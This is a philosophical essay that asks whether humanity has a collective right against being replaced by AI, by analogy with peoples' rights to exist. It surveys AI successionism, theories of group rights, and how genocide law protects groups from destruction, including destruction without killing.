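# Does humanity have a collective right to survive? The rights of peoples as a model for a human claim against AI replacement

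## What does it mean to say that humanity has a right not to be replaced?

Lawyers and political philosophers often hold that a people, such as the Welsh or the Kurds, has a right to go on existing. They mean something beyond each member's own right to life. Suppose a government took all the children of a small people and brought them up, kindly, in another language and under other names. It would kill nobody, but the people would be gone within a lifetime or so. Many who think about such cases conclude that the government would wrong the people itself, as well as the parents and the children. A right of this sort is a group right, which the group holds as a whole rather than each member holding it separately.

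Humanity is a group too, and some prominent figures in technology have said that AI systems may, or should, one day replace it. Replacement here means a future in which AI systems take humanity's place and no humans, or almost none, remain. The question is whether humanity has a claim against replacement that resembles a people's claim against destruction.

### Who welcomes a successor

Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by suitable AI would be acceptable or good. The best-known quarrel over it was between Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Business Insider's account. At Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Page accused him of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to the digital life forms of the future, and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Musk told the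 story again in April 2026, when he testified in his case against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that OpenAI exists because of Page's remark (Fortune, 2026). That claim about OpenAI's origin is Musk's own, and the defendants' lead lawyer attributed the lawsuit to sour grapes.

Page's reasons are known mainly through Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's account, retold in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page held that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, that restraining digital minds would be wrong, and that the best minds should win.

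Others have gone further in public. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella ran a symposium called "Worthy Successor", which Wired covered in June 2025. In the excerpt that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, Faggella says the "moral aim" of advanced AI is to produce an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, not humanity, set the future path of life. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) collects passages in which the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton use the gentler language of parenthood. Moravec calls future machines our "mind children", and Sutton compares them to children whom we guide and who then grow into their own beings.

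By 2026 the view had a name in the general press, "AI successionism." The journalist Sigal Samuel wrote about it for Vox and discussed it on Vox's podcast *The Gray Area*, whose description calls it a growing movement. According to Samuel, AI successionists think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values. She says they would hand the world over to AIs even if humans went extinct as a result.

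Musk's own position has since become less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Musk did not say in the post what would happen to humanity afterwards. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took the post as an endorsement of replacement. International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) that Musk was still highlighting the risks of AI.

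It is hard to tell how common these views are. The Wall Street Journal essay describes them as a niche position with influential believers, while the philosopher Émile Torres, a persistent critic, denies that they are fringe. Both judgements rest largely on public remarks and reports of private ones.

### Extinction with successors and without

People value the outcomes covered by "human extinction" very differently. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres contrasts philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want there to be no more creatures like us, with people who want our species to disappear because something "posthuman" has taken over. Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and for ever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. A successionist can look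 forward to terminal extinction while dreading final extinction.

The word "humanity" is also ambiguous. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, notes that many futurists count as human any successors we may have, even wholly non-biological ones, though sometimes only if their moral status is comparable to ours. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear next century without human extinction having occurred. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite things. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* (2024) likewise finds that philosophers do not clearly agree on what the term means.

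If AI successors count as humanity, replacement does not violate the right, because the right-holder survives. "Humanity" must therefore mean the biological species *Homo sapiens* as a whole. A defender of the right still has to justify this definition, because Moravec, by calling AI successors "mind children," in effect claims that they continue the human family.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes successionists, who want autonomous AIs to displace us, from people who hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres places Altman in the second camp. Altman, quoted in Torres (2026), *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, describes OpenAI's purpose as building tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres thinks the difference matters little in the end, because biological humans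 would soon die out in a world run by posthumans. People who expect humans and posthumans to coexist reject that prediction. Uploading also raises questions about personal survival that replacement by newly built AI does not, since someone who uploads their mind may believe that they have survived.

Loss of control is also different from replacement, which requires that humans be gone. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected humanity to be permanently disempowered under a benevolent AI, and who spoke of this matter-of-factly. Humans in that future would be alive but would no longer make the decisions. Teslo objects that such futures leave little room for human self-determination, which in law is a people's right to decide its own political status and development.

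### Rights, duties and standing

The word "right" has several meanings, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated in 1913. The most important one here is the claim-right, which consists in a duty that someone else owes the holder. For example, a landlord has a claim-right to the rent because the tenant has a duty to pay it. A liberty is much weaker. If two people spot a coin on the pavement, each is at liberty to pick it up, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first.

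Page's remark about letting the best minds win is consistent with humanity's right to exist being only a liberty. Humans may try to survive, digital minds may try to replace them, and whoever loses has no grievance. Hardly anyone denies that humanity has this liberty. A claim-right would go further, because somebody would then have a duty not to replace humanity in certain ways.

Saying that something would violate a claim-right is also different from saying that it would be terrible. Someone who burns the last copy of a great poem may act wrongly, but does not wrong the poem, because any duty to preserve it is not owed to the poem itself. Similarly, someone can believe that the end of humanity would be the worst event in history without believing that it would violate a right held by humanity. The argument from peoples works only if humanity itself would be wronged.

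A right against replacement also needs someone to bear the duty. The obvious candidates are the companies that build AI systems and the governments that could stop them. AI systems might also bear it, if they can have duties. It is harder to say whether living humans do, because a species also ends when its members stop having children, and few people want to say that anyone owes it to humanity to become a parent. How much the right demands depends heavily on which of these parties it binds, and on whether they must only refrain from replacing humanity or must also prevent others from doing so.

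Something has moral standing if someone can owe it a duty, and legal standing if it is entitled to bring a case before a court. It can have either without the other. A citizen outraged by a wasteful public contract has moral standing if anyone does, but many courts would reject the citizen's case for lack of a personal injury. A limited company can sue, though many philosophers doubt that anyone can wrong the company itself, as distinct from the people involved in it. Humanity has no legal representative, but this doesn't settle whether anyone could wrong it. Theorists of group rights also dispute whether a group needs moral standing of its own or can rely on that of its members.

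### The argument in steps

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. A people has a right to exist that does not reduce to its members' rights to life.
2. The grounds of that right also apply to humanity.
3. Replacement would violate such a right even if it violated no individual's rights.
4. So humanity has a claim-right against replacement.

Few authors defend the whole argument. The opening premise, about peoples, has a large literature in law and philosophy, most of it about minorities, indigenous peoples and nations. The remaining steps are a reconstruction from arguments made for other purposes. Teslo borrows the vocabulary of self-determination without arguing from the rights of peoples. Kulveit comes closer in a list of brief replies to successionists, which says that most humans want their children to inherit the future and that people now alive have no moral right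 to make extinction-level decisions for all the humans who might follow. This appeals to legitimacy and treats humanity as something that outlasts any one generation. But Kulveit does not derive it from a theory of group rights, and it could be defended without one.

The comparison between peoples and humanity depends on premise 2, and whether that premise is true depends on what grounds a people's right. Humanity looks like a poor candidate if the right rests on a shared language and common institutions, since it has thousands of languages and nearly two hundred states, but a much better one if the right rests on people's interest in seeing what they care about carried on after them.

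Premise 3 has its own difficulty, because a people can end without anyone violating its rights. If the young people of a mountain valley move to the city one by one, marry there and stop speaking the old dialect, something is lost, but perhaps nobody is to blame. The defender has to show that replacement is more like taking a people's children away than like young people gradually leaving the valley.

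Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that humanity has a claim-right not to be replaced. Competing claims, including any that AI systems might have, could still outweigh that right.

### Non-violent replacement

Most imagined AI catastrophes can't test the argument for a collective right. If AI systems killed everyone, they would violate the right to life of some eight billion individuals, which is enough to explain why the killing would be wrong. Testing the argument requires a case in which humanity is replaced without any individual being wronged.

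Suppose that people choose to have fewer and fewer children because work, friendship and play with AI systems suit them better than raising a family. AI systems run the farms and hospitals, and later, after ordinary votes, the ministries. Eventually the last child is born, and about a century later the last human dies, well looked after. The AI systems carry on with their own sciences, and perhaps their own pleasures. This is non-violent replacement, in which nobody is killed or coerced and the last humans die of old age without successors of their own kind. Deception would also wrong individuals, so suppose that nobody was deceived either.

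No one in this story is killed, so if it still wrongs humanity, the wrong must be something else, and a group right might explain it. Otherwise, a group right adds little to the rights that individuals already have, at least where replacement is concerned.

Other objections to extinction are weaker in this case. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death in Going Extinct will find little to object to in a gentle decline. Others may object to Being Extinct because of all the lives that never happen. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent, and that this difference is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. The astronomer Carl Sagan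 estimated that 500 trillion people would yet live if humanity lasted another ten million years. But if what matters is the amount of good life in the future, AI successors with good lives could supply as much, and might supply more. A right of humanity's own is one of the few objections that could still apply if the process were painless and the successors flourished.

Still, feeling uneasy about the story is weak evidence for such a right. Kulveit writes that the main paths to succession are force or trickery, and a reader who suspects this may be reacting to coercion, even though the story stipulates that there is none. Or the reader may just be sad about what happens, as people are about many things that nobody had a duty to preserve.

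### Why peoples are an attractive model

Page meant his word, usually spelled "speciesist", as an accusation. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species, and the term likens this to racism. Kulveit observes that successionists draw on the moral prestige of the civil-rights movement when they present the defence of humanity as bigotry against digital minds.

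People often defend humanity's claim by naming something that makes humans special, such as creativity, wisdom or consciousness. This is risky, because someone who grounds the claim in humanity's superior reasoning has to give it up when machines reason better. Kulveit warns that defences built on denying what AI can do will fail as capabilities advance, and that flatly denying AI systems any moral status is unsound.

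A people's right to exist does not depend on ranking above other peoples. The Welsh do not have to prove that their poetry is better than English poetry, or that they are kinder or cleverer than their neighbours, for it to be wrong to destroy them as a people. If humanity's right is of the same kind, someone who defends it can accept that AI systems may become wiser than humans, and that their interests count for just as much as human interests, and still object to replacement.

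The drawback of this model is that others can hold the right too, because it does not depend on being better than anyone else. If AI systems came to form something like a people, with a shared life they wanted to continue, defenders of humanity would have little ground for denying them the same right.

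## What is a group right, and who holds it?

A group right is held by the group itself, and others owe the duties that go with it to the group. The usual example is a nation's right to govern itself, which no citizen could hold or use alone. Many individual rights also depend on membership in a group, as the political philosopher Peter Jones points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Group Rights*. A citizen's right to vote is one, and a student's right to use the university library is another. The student has that right only as a member of the university, but it is still the student's own, so a librarian who turns the student away for no reason wrongs the student, not the university.

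When a state gives special rights to a minority, those rights may belong to the group or to its individual members. The philosopher Will Kymlicka coined the term "group-differentiated rights" for rights that a society gives to one group within it but not to everybody. Suppose the members of an indigenous minority may fish in waters that the state has closed to other people. If each member has that permission individually, it is an individual right, even though only members of the minority have it. If the minority as a whole has a right to govern itself, that is a group right. Both are group-differentiated, so writers who shorten Kymlicka's phrase to "group rights" fail to distinguish them.

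Courts can also be unclear about who holds a group right. In 1996 Chief Justice Lamer of the Supreme Court of Canada described aboriginal rights as "held only by aboriginal members of Canadian society", which could easily mean rights of individuals. The legal scholar Dwight Newman (2012), in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening Theory*, comments that lawyers now tend to treat Indigenous communities themselves as the holders. Who uses a right does not settle who holds it. In Newman's example, an Alaskan Yupik may have one right to fish in a river as an Alaskan and a further right to fish there as a member of the Yupik community. The further right exists because this kind of fishing makes the community's life go better, so Newman counts it as the community's right, even when one person exercises it.

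A legislature can create a legal group right by passing a law. But when a country's laws give a minority no rights, someone who protests that the state has ignored the minority's rights must mean moral rights. Many philosophers doubt that groups can have moral rights, though few people doubt that individuals can.

### Choices and interests

Disagreement about group rights partly follows an older disagreement about what rights do for their holders. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. If you promise to drive a friend to the airport, the friend can insist on it or let you off. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the holder of such a right "a small scale sovereign". The theory works well for promises and property, but as Leif Wenar's entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it has trouble with anyone who can't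 make such decisions. An infant cannot release people from their duties, so a strict will theorist has to conclude that infants have no rights, not even a right against torture. The theory also has trouble with rights that adults seem unable to give up, such as the right not to be enslaved.

Interest theorists hold that rights serve their holders' interests, which infants have. In Joseph Raz's version, X has a right when X is the kind of thing that can have rights and some aspect of X's well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. The reason must be sufficient because people have many interests that give them no rights. For example, you may have a strong interest in the lottery paying out on your spouse's winning ticket, but the lottery owes the money to your spouse.

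The word "sufficient" in Raz's formula also causes difficulties. Raz accepts that a journalist's right to keep sources secret rests largely on the public's interest in a free press. Frances Kamm objects that the journalist's own interest is then not sufficient to ground the right. Raz's formula is still the most widely cited account of rights, and most of the debate about group rights uses it.

### Which groups qualify

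If having rights depends on making choices, a group needs to be able to choose. Philosophers call this capacity group agency. For Peter French, whether a group has it depends on how the group is organised. People waiting at a bus stop are what he calls an aggregate, and any rights they have are just their individual rights added together. A conglomerate, such as the Red Cross or the Gulf Oil Corporation, remains the same organisation as people join and leave. As Corlett (1994) explains in *The Problem of Collective Moral Rights*, French distinguishes conglomerates by three features: procedures for deciding what to do, roles that give some members power over others, and standards for members that are generally stricter than those for people at large. French concludes that organisations of this kind are full moral persons, with rights and responsibilities.

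Christian List and Philip Pettit defend group agency more cautiously. For them, a group is an agent if it has states that work as beliefs and desires, and acts on them with a minimum of consistency. These attitudes depend on what the members think but can differ from it. For example, a hiring panel of three might appoint only people who are good at both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate is good at both, another thinks only the teaching is good, and the third thinks only the research is. A majority then approves of the teaching, and a different majority approves of the research. If the panel goes by those votes, it appoints the candidate, although two of its three members would have said no.

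List and Pettit don't think agency is enough for rights, since a robot could be an agent without having any. A group must also be able to take on obligations and benefit from those of others, as a company does when it signs a contract. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), a group can make and honour commitments when its members accept the guidance of an authorised spokesperson, or of a voice they have constructed for the group.

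Adina Preda, who accepts the will theory, holds that only groups with procedures for deciding together can have rights. An ethnic or linguistic group without such procedures has no rights as a group, although its members may have individual rights connected with their language or descent. An oil company could therefore have group rights, while a people scattered over several countries with no common institutions could not. Anyone who thinks that peoples are the clearest case of groups with rights will find this hard to accept. Corlett replies that if infants have rights despite being unable to choose, unorganised groups should not automatically be denied rights because they cannot choose.

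Interest theorists can count many more groups as right-holders. Keith Graham observes that a group can flourish or suffer injustice without acting. Larry May traces a group's moral status to the relationships among its members, which create common needs and interests. He holds that a group can suffer harm beyond the sum of the harms to its members.

Jones, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regards Newman's theory as the most developed of this kind. It covers corporations, churches, cultural groups and hockey teams. Robb (2012), in *Moral Theory, Autonomy, and Collective Rights*, summarises Newman's example of a team that plays on the pond in Bob's backyard. The team has an interest in the pond freezing over, and Bob shares it only because he is on the team. Newman makes a similar point about a linguistic minority that wants to run its own schools. Running them brings most members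 little except extra work, but the schools help the community flourish in the long term, which makes the members' lives better. Newman calls such an interest irreducibly collective because the group has it first and the members have it only through belonging to the group.

A sceptic might answer that the members put up with the extra work because of an ordinary interest, such as having people to talk to when they are old. On this point, hockey teams support Newman's view better than languages do, since it is hard to say what interest Bob would have in the ice if there were no team.

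### "Its" right or "their" right

Suppose that some group does have a right. Jones distinguishes two ways of understanding who holds it. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity with moral standing of its own, much as a person would. It is "its" right. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and it rests on their moral standing alone. It is "their" right. No member has it separately, so it is more than a bundle of individual rights, but nobody needs to believe in the group as a further being to which people owe duties. French and Newman have a corporate conception. (The vocabulary is a trap for readers, because Newman and several others write "collective rights" when they mean what Jones calls corporate ones.)

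Raz gave the most influential statement of the collective conception. He sets three conditions for a collective right:

1. The interests of human beings justify holding someone to be under a duty.
2. The interests concern a public good. People have them because they belong to a group, and they have a right to the good because it benefits them as members.
3. No single member's interest in the good is enough by itself to justify the duty.

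In economics, a public good is open to everyone in the group, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for the rest.

Jones illustrates the idea with a city whose heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. They have an interest in a network of walkways that would let them get about safely. The network would be a public good because every pedestrian could use it. One pedestrian's interest is too weak to oblige the city to build it, but the interest that all the pedestrians share may be strong enough. If so, they have a right to the network as a group, even though no individual pedestrian has that right.

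Interests that are individually too weak to justify a duty could justify one when there are enough of them. Suppose the walkways cost £30 million and are worth £300 to each pedestrian. One person can't reasonably demand that the city spend £30 million to provide a £300 benefit. With 150,000 pedestrians, the total benefit is £45 million, and the demand looks much more reasonable. Jones does not put prices on interests, though, and a duty may require more than benefits that exceed the cost.

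Jones uses the example of pedestrians to show how little a group might need in order to have a collective right, though he doesn't insist that pedestrians really have one. They have no leaders and no common way of life, and only their shared interest makes them a group for this purpose. Raz's wording suggests that people must already belong to a group before they can have a collective right, but Jones sees no good reason for that requirement.

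Another example is a linguistic minority that wants to use its language in courts and public offices. Its members have an interest in dealing with the state in the language they know best. Once the state prints its forms and trains its officials in that language, all the speakers can benefit, so the arrangement is a public good for them. A single speaker could hardly require a state to do this, but a hundred thousand perhaps could. Jones thinks it implausible to ignore the minority's size, given the public cost and the possibility that several minorities want the same thing. Raz would also count the interests of outsiders, so any interest other citizens have in the survival of the minority's culture could strengthen its case.

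The important difference between the examples is that a pedestrian could enjoy a safe walkway alone, while a speaker needs someone to talk to.

### Goods that nobody can enjoy alone

The legal theorist Denise Réaume bases an argument for group rights on what she calls participatory goods, such as language, which one person can enjoy only if others enjoy them too. Clean air is a public good but not a participatory one, because I benefit from breathing it whether or not you do. A convivial party is participatory, since nobody can be convivial alone. Réaume argues that an individual cannot have a right to a participatory good, so any right to it must belong to a group.

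The rights Réaume has in mind are against outsiders, who should not interfere with a linguistic minority's use of its language and may also have to help it with laws and resources. She rejects a right to make reluctant members speak the language, because that would be too heavy a burden on them.

Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, denies that only groups can have rights to participatory goods. His main example is a jazz trio. Stephen, the trumpeter, is tired and would rather stay at home, but he plays because he has obligations to the others and to the record label. The session goes well, and improvising together is still a participatory good even though Stephen took part only out of duty. So another member of the trio could have an individual right that Stephen play. Morauta calls a right that the shared activity take place an "actualization right".

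Morauta concedes that such rights may be fairly rare. One person's interest in speaking a native language is probably too weak to oblige others to converse in it. Friendship may require people to take part willingly, which would rule out a duty to provide it. What he calls conditional rights are much more common. These are rights to take part in a shared activity if enough others choose to. For example, nobody has a duty to marry you, but others may not stop you if you find a willing partner. Individuals can likewise have a right to speak their language with anyone who wants to speak it.

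Morauta's examples show that a good can be participatory without every right to it being a group right. Jones thinks that Réaume's conclusion needs a further moral assumption. If only one citizen had a right that the nation should govern itself, the others would live in a self-governing nation because of what that citizen was owed, not because they were entitled to it. The logic of rights allows this, but people find it unacceptable because they assume that citizens have equal standing. This equality makes the right look like one held by the whole nation.

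Conditional rights also don't guarantee that a language will survive. If all the other speakers of a language die or switch to another, the last speaker's conditional right is still intact, because nobody has interfered with it. Anyone who thinks a people has a right to the continued existence of its language must therefore claim more than a conditional right.

*Group rights and shared interests* (Preda 2013) raises a different problem for Réaume. A minority can claim mostly resources from outsiders, such as money for schools or television programmes. Outsiders cannot supply the conversation itself. Resources can be divided, so each speaker might simply have an individual right to a share. A right that others take part in the conversation could only be a right against fellow members. In Ireland, Preda notes, many people can speak Irish and have an interest in keeping it going but speak English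 from day to day. If all Irish speakers jointly had a right that Irish speakers use the language, the reluctant ones would have a right against themselves, which makes no sense. Preda concludes that a group can have rights against its members, a contentious idea in any case, only if it is an entity separate from them.

### What each conception costs

A defender of the corporate conception has to accept that a group has moral standing of its own. Jones, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects the usual objections to this idea. Jan Narveson insists that only individuals literally have values or deliberate, and George Rainbolt argues that groups do not feel anything, even though their members do. Some objectors appeal to value-individualism, the view that only the lives of individuals have ultimate value. Value-collectivists disagree, holding that some groups have value that does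 not reduce to their value for individuals.

Newman thinks that a group can hold rights without having ultimate value. A reporter may refuse to name a source, and so may the media company that employs the reporter. Both have this right because of the public's interest in the free flow of information, and few people think the company matters for its own sake. The example shows that it can make sense to give rights to such a body. It is less clear that a court would wrong the company itself by forcing it to name a source. A sceptic will say that only the reporter, the source and the public have a complaint.

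Once a group has standing of its own, its interests can also compete with those of its members. Preda expects this to happen with endangered minority languages, where the group may need people to speak the language even when using a different one would be in their own interest.

The collective conception avoids these problems, but it makes the strength of a right depend on the size of the group. Other things being equal, five hundred speakers of a language have a weaker claim than five hundred thousand, although the smaller language is probably in more danger. Raz can add the interest that outsiders have in the smaller language's survival, but then the strength of the minority's right depends partly on how much its language matters to other people. Many people also value rights because they protect individuals from being sacrificed for the greater total benefit of others. But if small interests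 can add up to a right, a large group could acquire rights that impose heavy burdens on a few outsiders.

Preda doubts that sharing an interest can create a group right. If sharing turned many weak interests into a new, weightier one, that interest would belong to the group over and above its members, and the right would be a corporate one after all. If the interests just add up, Preda compares them to an orchestra in which every instrument plays the same note, which makes the note louder but does not change it. Preda accepts that a sum of interests can justify a duty, but the right would then follow from the duty, whereas interest theorists such as Raz hold that rights are the reason for duties. This is a serious objection to Raz's theory of rights, but even if it succeeds, the duty to provide the pedestrians with walkways would remain.

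Changes in membership cause more trouble because, as Newman points out, if the members hold a right jointly, the holder changes every time somebody joins or leaves. Preda compares joint holding to several people lifting a heavy piece of furniture, where each person's effort is necessary. If a right to a cycle path worked like that, it would vanish as soon as one cyclist moved away, and new cyclists would have no part in it. But the comparison seems too strict. Raz requires only that no single person's interest be enough to justify the right, and any one of the 150,000 pedestrians in the invented city could leave without weakening the case for walkways. Jones adds that turnover may matter little in practice if new members have much the same interests as the old ones.

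That answer works less well for claims that reach far back in time. Poland lost its independence in 1795 and regained it in 1918, after everyone who remembered the loss had died. People naturally think of this as one nation recovering what belonged to it. On the collective conception, the Poles who lost the right and the Poles who regained it were different holders, so defenders of that conception have to explain how the claim passed from one generation to the next. The corporate conception needs no such explanation, because the nation held the right throughout.

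Preda concludes that rights based on interests belong either to individuals or to groups in the corporate sense. Jones sees no need to choose one conception for every case, since some group rights may be corporate and others collective.

### What a group owes its members and outsiders

Newman gives groups moral standing but does not want them to disregard individuals. He starts from what he calls the humanistic principle, that the well-being of individual people is what ultimately matters, and adds two requirements.

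Under the service principle, a group's claims on its members are legitimate only if they serve the members' interests. The group must serve its continuing membership over the long term, but not everything it does has to suit every member. Newman notes that a union may have a right to call a strike even though it goes against some workers' interests. Robb quotes Newman's test for the Québécois community, which is whether having the community is morally preferable to what people could achieve without it.

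Robb objects that Newman treats personal autonomy as one important value among several. According to Robb, followers of Kant cannot accept this because they give autonomy a more fundamental role in morality. Newman concedes that people with this view of autonomy may well reject the account, but replies that they would have to reject value-collectivism too.

Under the mutuality principle, a group must also have regard for the well-being of outsiders, both individuals and other groups. A minority that claims schools in its own language, for instance, cannot ignore the burden the schools would place on its neighbours. The group must give outsiders' interests "due weight", but Newman does not say exactly how much weight is due. Robb explains that any precise answer would depend on a particular moral or political theory, and Newman wants people with different theories to be able to use the framework.

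## What does the law against genocide protect?

In 1948 states adopted the Genocide Convention to protect the existence of certain groups. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, described the treaty's purpose in roughly those words in 1951. Philosophers may doubt that groups can have moral rights, but anyone who argues that a people has a right to exist is likely to cite this treaty. It therefore matters what the treaty protects groups from, and whether states owe that protection to the groups themselves.

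### Lemkin's word and the 1946 resolution

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin introduced the word "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), forming it from the Greek for a race or tribe and the Latin for killing. Lemkin had collected the decrees by which Nazi Germany ruled the countries it occupied, and found that, besides committing mass murder, the occupiers changed the language of schools, rigged exchange rates to impoverish people, and kept birth rates down by deporting men for forced labour. Lemkin used "genocide" to mean the whole coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life. In the 1945 article *Genocide: A Modern Crime*, Lemkin wrote that groups treated in this way "wither and die like plants that have suffered a blight".

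According to Lemkin, genocide is directed against the national group "as an entity", and individuals suffer it as members of the group. This does not imply the corporate conception, on which the group has moral standing of its own. Lemkin was describing what the perpetrators attack, and people can attack something that has no moral standing, such as a statue.

The UN General Assembly went further in December 1946, when it called genocide "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups" in Resolution 96(I), *The Crime of Genocide*, and compared it with homicide, which denies an individual's right to live. If the comparison is exact, a destroyed people has been wronged in the same way as a murder victim. But the Assembly also condemned genocide because humanity loses the cultural and other contributions of the destroyed groups, which would be a reason to forbid it even if groups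 had no rights.

### The definition of 1948

Two years later the Assembly adopted the *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948). Article II lists five acts:

1. killing members of the group;
2. causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
3. deliberately subjecting the group to conditions of life meant to destroy it physically, in whole or in part;
4. imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group;
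5. forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

These acts are genocide only if whoever commits them intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part. The number of deaths does not determine whether a crime is genocide. Well over a million people died under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979, most of them from the Khmer majority. In 2018 a UN-backed tribunal convicted two of the regime's leaders of genocide, but those convictions covered only crimes against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. The tribunal treated the deaths of other Cambodians as crimes against humanity, a category that covers widespread or systematic attacks on civilians of any group.

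The 1946 resolution had mentioned political groups, but the drafters of the Convention left them out. Some delegates argued that people join and leave political groups too easily. Others worried that governments would refuse to sign a treaty that might restrict how they dealt with rebels at home.

The words "as such" require more than prejudice. In 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that attackers must intend to destroy a group, in addition to choosing victims because they belong to it. A gang that murders members of a minority out of hatred, but without intending to destroy the minority, does not commit genocide.

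Intent to destroy a group "in part" means intent to destroy a substantial part of it. The leading case is that of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general tried by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The judges treated the Muslims of Srebrenica, about 40,000 people, as a substantial part of the Bosnian Muslims, who numbered about 1.4 million. They considered the town's strategic and symbolic importance as well as the numbers.

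The UN tribunal for Rwanda gave the clearest judicial statement that the group itself is a victim of genocide. When it convicted the mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu in 1998, it reasoned that perpetrators choose people for their membership in a group, so the group is a victim as well as the individual.

### Ending a group without killing

Martin (2026) points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the legal definition does not in principle require any killing. A group that has no children, or loses all those it has, will disappear even if its adults live to old age. The acts against births and children are therefore the closest thing in law to non-violent replacement.

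The judges in the Akayesu case listed sterilisation, forced birth control, separating the sexes and forbidding marriage as examples of measures to prevent births. In 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial body in London chaired by the barrister Geoffrey Nice, concluded that China had committed genocide through forced sterilisation and contraception, although the tribunal had no evidence of mass killing. China rejects the accusation. According to *Genocide by Preventing Births* (Radhakrishnan and Grey, 2026), the International Court of Justice became the first international court to find genocide by preventing births on 19 November 2026, when it ruled on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (DeHahn, 2026) lists official attempts to restrict births and the killing of infants among the evidence.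 Since Myanmar's forces had also killed Rohingya on a large scale, the case did not test whether birth restrictions alone would have been enough for a finding of genocide.

Taking children is an old way to destroy a people. During the Second World War, German officials took Polish children they judged racially suitable, gave them German names and placed them with German families. The officials often cared about the children's health because they wanted them to grow up as healthy Germans.

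Intent is harder to establish when officials believe they are helping the children they remove. For much of the twentieth century, Australian authorities removed Aboriginal children from their families. In *Kruger v Commonwealth* (1997), the High Court of Australia found that an ordinance allowing such removals in the Northern Territory did not authorise genocide, because officials had to use their powers in the interests of Aboriginal people. *Bringing Them Home*, the report of a national inquiry published the same year, concluded that the removals were genocidal. It argued that a principal aim had been to absorb the children into the white population so that Aboriginal people would disappear as a distinct group, and that officials' belief that the children would benefit did not change this.

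The inquiry's reasoning seems better. A government can sincerely believe that children will be happier as members of another people and, for that reason, intend to end the people they were born into. A benevolent motive therefore does not rule out an intent to destroy the group.

### Cultural genocide

The Convention's provision on the transfer of children began as part of a proposed ban on cultural genocide. The UN Secretariat's first draft, which Lemkin helped to prepare in 1947, divided genocide into physical, biological and cultural kinds. Cultural genocide included banning a group's language, destroying its books and monuments, and taking its children. The two other experts who worked on the draft, Henri Donnedieu de Vabres and Vespasian Pella, thought that including cultural genocide stretched the idea of genocide too far.

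A committee of states kept a narrower version in 1948, covering attacks on language, schools, libraries and places of worship. That October, delegates in the General Assembly's legal committee voted 25 to 16, with four abstentions, to leave it out. The Danish delegate thought it showed no sense of proportion to put gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same treaty. Some states with indigenous or immigrant minorities also wanted to protect their assimilation policies. Greece then proposed restoring the transfer of children as an act of genocide, and the committee agreed. In *The Holocaust, Genocide and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem*, the historian A. Dirk Moses argues that Lemkin made the concept of genocide broad for political reasons, to cover both the Jews and the other peoples under Nazi occupation, and that the Convention then narrowed it.

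Courts have mostly followed the 1948 vote. In the Krstić case, the trial judges held in 2001 that a campaign against a group's culture alone is not genocide, even if it aims to erase the group's identity. The appeal judges confirmed in 2004 that the law covers only physical or biological destruction. Krstić's lawyers had argued that sparing the women and children of Srebrenica showed there was no intent to destroy the community. The judges answered that killing the men gravely harmed the community's ability to have children and might have condemned it to extinction.

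One of the appeal judges, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, partly dissented. He agreed that the acts must come from the Convention's list, but argued that the intended destruction need not be physical or biological. In his view, characteristics such as a shared culture make people a group, so someone who uses killings to destroy those characteristics intends to destroy the group even if most members survive. Germany's Constitutional Court had taken a similar view in 2000. Shahabuddeen's argument about what a group is is strong, but the International Court of Justice has not adopted it. In 2007 the Court found conclusive evidence that people had deliberately destroyed religious and cultural buildings in Bosnia, but held that this was not one of the acts listed in Article II.

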